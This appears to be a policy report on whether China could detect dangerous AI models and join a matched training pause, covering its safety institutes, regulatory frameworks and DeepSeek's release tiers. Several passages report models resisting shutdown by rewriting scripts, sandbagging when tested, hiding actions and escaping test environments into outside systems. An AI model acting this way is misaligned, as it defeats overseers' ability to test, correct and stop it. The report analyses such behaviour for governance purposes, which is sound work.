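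CnAISDA's foreign contacts continued in smaller settings. In March 2026, its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on international cooperation over extreme AI risks. The visitors presented research on how countries might design an agreement to limit such risks and verify compliance (I-AIIG, 2026). A matched pause would need both an agreement and a way to verify it. The meeting let Chinese experts discuss these problems before any government had to negotiate over them.

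At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA held a closed evening discussion with more than 70 participants, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea (I-AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). Yao described new work at Tsinghua on automated testing of frontier models and named long-horizon loss of control as one of three main risks. Another speaker, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "maturity model" for AI safety. Such models usually grade how well an organisation manages a problem, so a company could score well and still have built a dangerous system.

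The move from a public plenary to a private evening event may mean that CnAISDA has lost some standing, or equally that the experts wanted to speak more freely. Foreign officials are probably more candid without a live stream. I-AIIG writes in its account that CnAISDA will continue its evaluation research and standards work, but reports no joint test with a foreign institute and no new commitments from companies.

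The network also faces an obstacle from the US government, which put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, restricting exports of American technology to it. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage technical exchanges. Joint tests would be especially awkward, because the two sides would have to share methods and perhaps software.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

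In 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new body would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the body at the Shanghai conference that July, and it became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year later.

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. By November the Chinese foreign ministry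 counted 38 founding members.

WAICO has much that CnAISDA lacks. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Its members are governments, its permanent headquarters is in Shanghai, and Xi himself announced its creation. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

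WAICO has a different purpose, though. The agreement includes safety among its aims, but foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Yicai reported. At the July conference, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects WAICO to steer those countries towards Chinese AI products and to compete with Western-led bodies. Neither building capacity abroad nor expanding China's influence gives WAICO a reason to test whether a Chinese model is dangerous.

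WAICO's membership is the bigger problem for a pause. Asia Society found no major Western democracy among the founding signatories, and the United States and Britain have not joined. It might one day help spread safety rules among countries that use Chinese models, but it can't connect Beijing with the governments that oversee the leading American developers or run the most experienced testing institutes.

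The prediction has therefore come only partly true. WAICO has taken over the public side of China's AI diplomacy and is now the body Chinese leaders promote. CnAISDA has kept the technical contacts, and it hosted people from the British and American delegations two days after the WAICO signing. WAICO was still getting organised in November, when Guo spoke of moving it towards actual operation. Direct talks between Beijing and Washington could make both bodies less important as channels, although officials would still need experts who understood the tests.

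### What it would take for a finding to start a pause

The government would first have to make someone responsible for testing models. It could create a secretariat for CnAISDA with its own testers, or name one member as the national evaluator and let the others review its work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills but competes with the companies it would judge. CAICT has less of a conflict, but it answers to MIIT, which also promotes the industry. A small separate team that borrowed staff from both might be the easiest to trust.

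That team would need access to models before release. The CAC could share the unfiltered test accounts it receives during filings. These would help with new public services but would not reveal a model that a company used only internally, so developers would also have to announce large training runs and let the evaluators test saved copies of the model during training.

Requiring a named official to respond would be the hardest change. Under current arrangements, the best route is probably through CAICT, which could take a finding to MIIT. MIIT could then ask for a cybersecurity review and a halt to training during the review, or it could decide to do nothing.

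A rule could close that gap by setting a deadline for officials and specifying what happens if they miss it. For example, the CAC might have 72 hours to answer a serious finding, and the company would have to keep the weights private until it answered, even if the deadline passed. Those 72 hours would have fitted into the four days between the joint test of Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights. The hold would lead the company to press officials for an answer, whereas officials who didn't want to take responsibility could simply wait if the release were allowed to go ahead without one.

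## Who in China would notice that a pause was needed

A developer's own engineers would probably be the first to notice that a new model was dangerous, because they can test it months before anyone outside has access. Chinese officials now describe many of the warning signs in detail, and several Chinese groups know how to test for them. But no rule clearly requires a company to tell the government what it finds in an unreleased model, and officials have set no binding threshold for stopping development.

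### The signs officials worry about

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework between September 2024 and September 2026. Each new version treats loss of control as a more immediate problem than the one before.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) described loss of control as a future scenario in which AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked that principle to threats to human survival.

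TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. A developer that relied on a single low score might therefore miss the most worrying models.

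The preface also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can predict and control. Self-improvement would happen mostly inside companies, where a regulator that reviews public chatbots is unlikely to see it.

Not all experts close to the state have considered this urgent. *AI Safety in China #24* covered a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because the think tank thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. That was before version 3.0, and the incidents since then may have changed some minds.

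### What the risk grades can do

Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC lists three criteria for choosing a grade: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 3.0 keeps these criteria and includes an instruction to match the response to the grade.

Two of the criteria depend on how people use a system, so they would reveal little about a model still in training. A model that 200 engineers use to build its successor has a tiny scale of use, while a mediocre chatbot might have 100 million users. Only the level of intelligence would clearly raise the first model's grade, and the result would depend on how much weight assessors gave that criterion.

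Whatever the grade, the framework can't require a company to stop training. Dehao Zhang's overview *China* describes version 1.0 as neither a law nor a national standard. The Carnegie Endowment also calls version 2.0 non-binding, but thinks the framework may show which technical standards and regulations will come next. A principle in version 3.0 calls for "timely measures" against risks to human survival but doesn't name a halt to development as one such measure. The same principle asks for tolerance towards AI research.

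The framework's advice on training is about which data to use. Version 2.0 recommends that developers exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Following this advice could make a model less dangerous, but it wouldn't help a developer recognise when to stop.

### Who tests for dangerous abilities

The industry ministry, MIIT, is building its own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre led by the ministry began recruiting companies and experts for the project in July 2026. The centre planned to combine human checks with automated fuzzing, which feeds a model many unusual inputs to find failures.

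The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None directly measures whether a model can hack a network or escape human control. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the standard for model filings, so the centre may be building a better test of much the same things. The benchmark would also try to "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. This measures how easily a user can get past the safeguards, but not how much damage the model could then do.

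The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. The first version, from July 2025, set two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that safeguards should be strengthened, and a red line marks an intolerable risk, at which development, deployment or both should be suspended.

This is a much clearer stop rule than anything in TC260's principles. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, it found none past a red line, although most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. But neither organisation can make another company run the tests or act on the results.

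Concordia AI also monitors frontier models on a public platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July. On 12 August, an update in its *AI Safety in China* reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Chinese developers kept releasing new models that autumn. Concordia AI is an independent organisation, and no official has to respond when it reports that a model has crossed a threshold.

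Other Chinese testers have found warning signs. The think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai safety lab linked to Fudan University examined five of the main open-weight models and could already measure early forms of the behaviour that might lead to a loss of control. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

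Some warnings have come from abroad. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials could read about this in the news, but a foreign institute normally can't test a Chinese model until its developer has released it.

### Why testers need the model without its filters

Concordia AI evaluated the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at DeepSeek's request and published the results on 25 November. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without the company's external safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

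The difference affects how easily a tester would notice the problem. If the trials are independent and the model tampers with the script at a rate p, the chance that it behaves well in all of n trials is (1 − p)^n. For five trials this gives:

Safeguards off: 0.60^5 ≈ 0.08

Safeguards on: 0.88^5 ≈ 0.53

A tester who ran five trials through the protected service would therefore miss the behaviour more than half the time. The tester would need about 20 trials to have the same chance of catching it as in five trials without the safeguards.

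The 40 percent figure is also more relevant to a pause, because people who download a model's weights don't get the safeguards that run on the company's servers, and the company's own engineers may work without them. CAC officials already receive an unfiltered test account when a company files a model, so they could run a shutdown test themselves.

They would need to run the evaluation earlier than Concordia AI did. If "0813" in the model's name is its release date, as in the names of earlier DeepSeek models, the results came out 104 days after the model. An evaluation that late can't stop anyone from downloading the current version, though it can still improve the next one.

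### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI's evaluation, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes how evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

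For each of the four risks, DeepSeek then compares the model with its rivals and puts it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses each risk separately because a model with an ordinary overall score may still be unusually good at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
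|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A comparison with its red lines, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by its ethics committee |

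DeepSeek tests every model without its external safeguards before publishing the weights. A model cleared for DeepSeek's website or API still needs separate approval before its weights are published. This is an improvement on the government's filing system, which probably doesn't cover published weights.

The tiers are weak because their thresholds rise as competing models improve. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 would be in L2. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the best open-weight score becomes 65, and a later model that scores 64 would be in L1. Similarly, a model that scores 82 would be in L3 today. If an American company then launched one that scored 90, the first model would drop to L2, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

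DeepSeek can reasonably defend its lowest tier, because holding back a model protects few people if criminals can already download a stronger one. For the higher tiers, the red lines should limit how far the standard can drift. The policy takes its red-line categories from the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders will have trouble checking how much danger it accepts.

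The strictest tier may also rarely apply for now. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to seven months, which would put most strong DeepSeek models in L2. If American developers paused and DeepSeek continued, its models would reach L3 after about half a year. DeepSeek would then have to meet its toughest conditions before publishing their weights, but it could still train the models and use them internally.

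DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from teams such as safety, legal, policy and product, and the committee can invite outside experts. The company requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the people who manage releases. But the committee's regular members all work for DeepSeek, and some may badly want a new model to be released.

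### Does any developer promise to stop training?

None of the Chinese developers' published promises described here commits them to stop training. If DeepSeek finds a risk unacceptable, it won't release the model. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability, among other measures. Those other measures could include a halt to training, but the list doesn't mention one, and removing an ability might require more training.

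DeepSeek's ethics committee might also be able to suspend a training run under the 2023 research ethics rules, if those rules cover the company's work on new models. But the published policy describes only the committee's role in releases.

Other leading companies also took safety measures in 2026, most of them in the autumn.

| Developer | What it did | What this limits |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security, then released the weights in stages | Publication of weights |
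| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | What the released model can do |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a stronger version closed | Public use and publication of weights |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page safety report on Hy4, with independent tests | Nothing directly, but outsiders can see the results |

Thorbecke describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks in such a report. She also cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 percent, or about 31. The companies may have run many more tests than they published, but an official who relied on public reports would have known almost nothing about most of the models.

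The 17 companies' voluntary commitments of December 2024 contain no promise to stop training either.

Two American developers recently went further. OpenAI announced on 18 November 2026 that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January to allow more time for work on safeguards. Both companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them, but the decisions show that a frontier developer can delay training for safety reasons. A Chinese company could add the same option to its policy.

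A limit on releases might still slow training indirectly. A company earns little from a model it can't sell or publish, so it may decide not to spend money on a larger one. This effect would be weakest for a model that was very good at AI research, because the company could still profit by using it to build the next model.

### From the laboratory to an official

Lingshan, the invented model in the earlier example of a CAC filing, shows where a warning could stop being passed on. In April, its engineers find that it is very good at breaking into computer networks.

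| Step | Who would take it | Do they have to? |
|---|---|---|
| Test Lingshan's hacking ability | The engineers | No |
| Tell the managers | The engineers | Only if the company's own rules say so |
| Hold back the weights | The managers or an ethics committee | Only if the company's own rules say so |
| Stop training the successor | The managers or an ethics committee | No |
| Tell the CAC or MIIT | The company | Probably not, unless Lingshan causes an incident |
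| Warn the top leaders | The CAC or MIIT | No known deadline or threshold |

A warning is most likely to get lost between the company and the government. CAC rules in force since November 2025 require most companies to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies also expect companies to report significant AI incidents. But a worrying test result isn't obviously an incident, and AI Safety in China points out that the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks.

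If Lingshan escaped from its test environment and broke into a hospital's network, that would clearly be an incident, and the hospital might also report the attack. Officials would then hear about the danger within hours, but only after it had harmed someone, and they might hear nothing if the test environment contained Lingshan.

The rules on AI agents have a similar gap. The May 2026 guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. A company could follow all of this advice without telling the government what it had found. Chinese standards also allow developers to hire outside assessors, as DeepSeek did, but Beijing hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports.

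The company could still warn officials. Chinese AI companies meet regulators often, and a manager who hid a serious danger would risk severe punishment if it came out later. But officials might respond by stopping Lingshan while five rival developers carried on, or by telling the company to hand over a model that the security services found useful. An engineer who went to the authorities without permission could lose their job. Managers who weren't sure how dangerous Lingshan was would have good reasons to keep testing and wait.

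This gap would also affect the new contacts between Beijing and Washington. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the two governments' agreement in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence". Chinese officials can use the channel only for dangers they already know about.

The government could close most of the gap with a reporting duty tied to the existing thresholds. If a model crossed a yellow line, even during training, its developer would have 24 hours to tell a named office at the CAC. If it crossed a red line, the developer would also have to suspend the training run until that office replied. Officials would have to keep the thresholds fixed as companies released stronger models, and send their own testers to check some of the results. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by running an easier test.

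## Whether Beijing would choose to stop on its own

If a warning about a dangerous model did reach senior officials, they would probably be willing to hold back that one model, because they would lose little and could do it quietly. They would be much less willing to accept a halt to training across the industry, which would set back goals the leadership has chosen. Xi Jinping has not called for such a halt in his warnings about AI.

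### Who would decide

The CAC could delay a single chatbot by leaving its filing unfinished. It could not stop training that way, because training depends on data centres, chips and investment that other ministries oversee, and Chinese ministries cannot give each other orders. Responsibility is also split among senior leaders, with Cai Qi helping to oversee the CAC and Ding Xuexiang overseeing technology policy. If they disagreed over a halt, Xi and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee would have to decide.

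The Party also treats AI as a matter of national security. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* lists AI among ten newly designated security domains, led by the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. Political security, which includes the survival of Party rule, takes precedence over all the others.

Even the narrower question of limiting foreign access to Chinese models involved more than the CAC. According to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), the commerce ministry led the summer talks with companies.

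In an essay summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind one of the draft AI laws, proposed writing into law a State Council power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. The power was meant for extreme cases, such as a superintelligent system that threatened human survival, and he wanted strict criteria to prevent its abuse. Zhou admitted that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. China's leaders could act without one, as they did when they closed most of the tutoring industry with a policy document.

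### Why the leadership might act

The best evidence that the leadership might act comes from Xi. On 17 July 2026 he spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026). Nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets his remarks as a change of tone, from treating AI as a technology that might go wrong to treating it as one that is going wrong.

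The leadership's concern is older than these speeches. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that the official summary contained the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which the government had not used about AI before. The summary didn't mention artificial general intelligence or even generative AI, so it's unclear which systems the leaders had in mind. But Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed them, warned publicly three months later that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improved itself.

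The Communist Party tries to control information, companies and online discussion, so it has an obvious reason to fear a technology that nobody controls. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on the July speech, notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy. The term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi spoke suggests a broader meaning, which includes preserving human judgement and power. Leaders who held that view might restrict AI even if they didn't share Western researchers' fears about superintelligence.

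Cyberattacks are a more immediate worry. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay in September 2026 setting out six main risks from AI. Chen wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He also worried about "hostile forces" using deepfakes and social media bots to spread political rumours, according to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026).

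The same month, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. The technology investor Kevin Xu told AFP that the cybersecurity effects of AI agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns (AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

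Most of these fears give officials a reason to restrict something other than training.

| What officials might fear | What they would probably restrict | Effect on training in China |
|---|---|---|
| Politically harmful content | Public chatbots and apps | Little |
| Foreign attackers with American models | Foreign technology in sensitive systems | A reason to train faster |
| Criminals using Chinese open-weight models | Publication of weights | Little |
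| Theft of Chinese technology | Exports, foreign access and staff travel | Little |
| Loss of control inside a Chinese developer | Internal use and training | Could stop it |

Officials have acted on the fear of theft. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. That summer, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's leading models, which is consistent with the same fear. Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* relays Reuters' view that Beijing now considers cutting-edge AI a critical national asset. A government that sees AI this way may keep a powerful model secret, but it has less reason to stop building one.

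### Why it might prefer to continue

Xi began his July speech with openness and innovation, urging countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", and only then turned to safety. Even there, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept". He later compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability.

Some advocates of stronger AI controls emphasise the other half of the speech. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that supports a global halt, quotes Xi's warning about loss of control as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The quotation supports that reading, but a government that wants coordination may still be unwilling to stop alone.

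China's plans consistently favour growth, and they are stronger evidence of its priorities than the order of points in a speech. In 2017 the government set a goal of making the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The April 2025 Politburo session that warned of unprecedented risks also promised AI companies tax incentives, government purchases and help with financing. Xi told the same session that China needed a competitive edge in AI and self-reliance in advanced chips.

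The official formula for balancing these aims is "coordinating development and security". Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, calls it a major principle of Party governance and notes that the Party has adopted it for the five-year plan that began in 2026. The formula includes no rule for what officials should do when the two aims conflict. AI Frontiers judged in late 2025 that frontier safety came second to AI development and economic growth.

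A training halt would also set China back in its competition with the United States. If Chinese developers stopped training for six months while American companies kept their present pace, the current lag of four to seven months would grow to roughly 10 to 13 months. Chinese companies might recover some of this time by learning from newer American models, but the leadership couldn't count on it. Chen has accused advanced countries of maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up, so he would probably find a self-imposed delay hard to accept.

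Open-weight models give China influence abroad that the leadership doesn't want to lose. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls their popularity a once-in-a-generation opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. The models have also been useful for cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work, The Straits Times reported. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity (Axios). Holding back such a model would keep it from defenders as well as attackers.

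Developers need foreign customers too. In Asia Society's report on the July conference, Alvin Wang Graylin finds that text-based AI earns little in China and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. Local leaders also have reason to resist a halt to frontier training, because Graylin writes that their superiors assess them on job creation, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A halt would hurt all of these except social stability, which it would help only if officials believed the danger was real.

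### What the analysts disagree about

The analysts who covered the July conference agree that Xi gave safety more attention than before and that Beijing still supports open models. None predicts that China will stop training. They disagree about what the leaders fear, whether that fear has reached the regulators, and how much growth Beijing would give up because of it.

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society report, calls Xi's safety remarks groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher at the conference joked that they "could have been written by me". Arcesati is more cautious, though she thinks Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might show a growing worry that models themselves behave unpredictably. If Triolo is right, the leadership might one day see danger in a model that its developer hasn't released, whereas leaders who mainly fear misuse would consider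 limits on release sufficient.

Graylin went to the same conference as Triolo and was less impressed, because he found the regulators still preoccupied with content. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in Beijing and thinks officials would be more receptive to joint work against hackers and people seeking biological or chemical weapons. Triolo drew heavily on what he saw of the safety institutes, which may explain much of the difference between their views.

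Graylin's account of the regulators has weakened since July. In September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks, and TC260 released a new safety framework later that month. The regulators now discuss these dangers, even if their filing tests don't yet cover them.

If Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group is right that technical progress made China's leaders take model safety more seriously, their concern should grow as models improve, but so will the military and commercial value of continuing. Lu also suggests a less reassuring motive: Beijing needs to engage with other countries' fears if it wants to lead on AI governance. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic. A decision that requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a popular model because of its hacking ability, would be better evidence of concern about safety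 than another speech.

Schaefer makes the strongest case that Beijing would accept such costs. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), she argues that Xi puts stability ahead of near-term gains, and AI's long-term development ahead of being first to build the most advanced model. She thinks these priorities explain both Beijing's willingness to slow model releases and its hard line on Nvidia imports. The limits on chip purchases show that Beijing will make its own developers wait, but it imposed them largely to build up a domestic industry. It has not yet shown that it would accept a similar delay for safety.

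Kristy Loke, a research fellow who also contributed to the Asia Society report, expects officials to prohibit clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities" while letting careful developers experiment. She sees little incentive for a blanket ban on open models. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI much like electricity or cars, as very useful and ultimately manageable through regulation. Governments recall faulty cars and set speed limits, but they don't normally stop the whole industry from designing new cars.

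### Three decisions

The most likely halt is holding back a single model. Officials could leave every other developer alone, and the company could keep using the model while it worked on safeguards. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights showed that a leading company can hold back a model without much damage. But Z.ai chose that delay itself, and there is no well-documented case of Chinese officials holding back a frontier model because of its hacking ability. Officials might also let the security services use a model while it is held back.

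An industry-wide slowdown in releases is possible but less likely. Officials would probably call it a review of the most capable models rather than a halt, and leave existing apps running. A long queue for the pre-release tests that Schaefer expects would also slow releases. But in October the commerce ministry promised almost immediate export licences for new open-source releases, a strong sign that the government did not want to slow them at the time.

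Beijing is unlikely to stop training on its own unless its view of the danger changes. Its leaders would have to believe that a model could cause a disaster before anyone released it, and that its developer couldn't make it safe while continuing to train. They would also have to accept a wider gap with the United States. Even then, they might prefer to move the most dangerous work to a guarded state facility. This would give the Party more control over the model but do little to reduce the risk that it might escape.

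### After a serious accident

An accident could change the leaders' view quickly. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, rated loss of control as very severe but gave it a fairly low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A serious incident inside China would make that estimate hard to defend. Tse says incidents abroad and rapid gains in capability have already moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities.

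Beijing's response to an AI-enabled attack would depend on who seemed to be at fault. If foreign hackers used an American model to black out a Chinese city, leaders would probably blame the United States and spend more on AI for defence. If criminals used a modified Chinese model to attack Chinese hospitals, the obvious response would be to limit the publication of model weights. The second case is plausible, because in August 2026 the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

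A training halt would be most likely if a Chinese developer's agent escaped during an internal test and damaged outside systems. Officials could stop that company's training within days and order other developers to check for the same fault. If several of them found it, the leadership would have a reason to stop training at all the developers.

China's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear disaster suggests what such a halt might look like. On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake in Japan, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear power plants and ordered safety checks at existing ones. Approvals resumed in late 2012, and operating reactors ran throughout. A similar halt in AI might block large new training runs for a year or more while companies kept using their finished models. But China could burn more coal while it delayed new reactors, and AI developers have no comparable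 substitute for training new models. The nuclear delay also gave no rival a strategic lead.

Smaller incidents have not led Beijing to stop development so far. After Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered Moonshot to stop training.

Leaders might also face less public pressure than in a democracy. Xu told AFP that AI safety issues don't go viral or end up in court in China as they do in America. A company or local government could try to hide an accident, and censors could limit discussion of one that became known. The decision would then depend even more on whether someone told the leadership the truth about what had happened.

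## Whether a Chinese halt could be matched to a Western one

Beijing would have less to fear from a halt if American developers stopped too. In a matched pause, each country halts only if the other makes a comparable halt. But no Western government has a law written to stop a frontier training run, and the powers these governments have or want often cover different activities from China's powers. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not agreed to any halt.

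### What Western governments can stop

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, while Chinese testers have no official body to send such a warning to.

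The Act also gives officials early notice. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the level at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk". The 145-day run in the earlier example would reach that level in about two weeks, and the company would know this from its plans before starting. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could know about a run and still be unable to stop it. The leading American and Chinese developers also do most of their training outside Europe.

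In the United States, CAISI can test models but can't block their release. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

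By November some American politicians had moved closer to his position. On 18 November California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Independent testers would check models during training and before release. The next day three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would give the federal government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses.

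None of these proposals is law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would count as an emergency or an immediate danger. California's incoming governor has said that, starting in January, he will work with the legislature on the recommendations.

Britain is at a similar stage. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules. The government has no power to halt a model's deployment, weak control over training and internal use, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants the government to close these gaps but accepts that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction build most leading models.

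The table pairs each Western arrangement with its nearest Chinese equivalent.

| Arrangement | Who finds the danger | Who orders the halt | What stops | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act | Commission staff, scientific panel | Commission | Sale or publication in the EU | No fixed deadline | Developer, in EU courts |
| **China:** CAC filing | CAC reviewers | CAC | New public services | At once, by leaving the review unfinished | Nobody, in practice |
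| **US:** CAISI | Its testers, by agreement | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |
| **China:** Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT | Their testers, mostly after release | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |
| **California:** recommendations, not law | Independent testers | The state | Dangerous systems, possibly self-improvement | Immediately | Unsettled, probably the courts |
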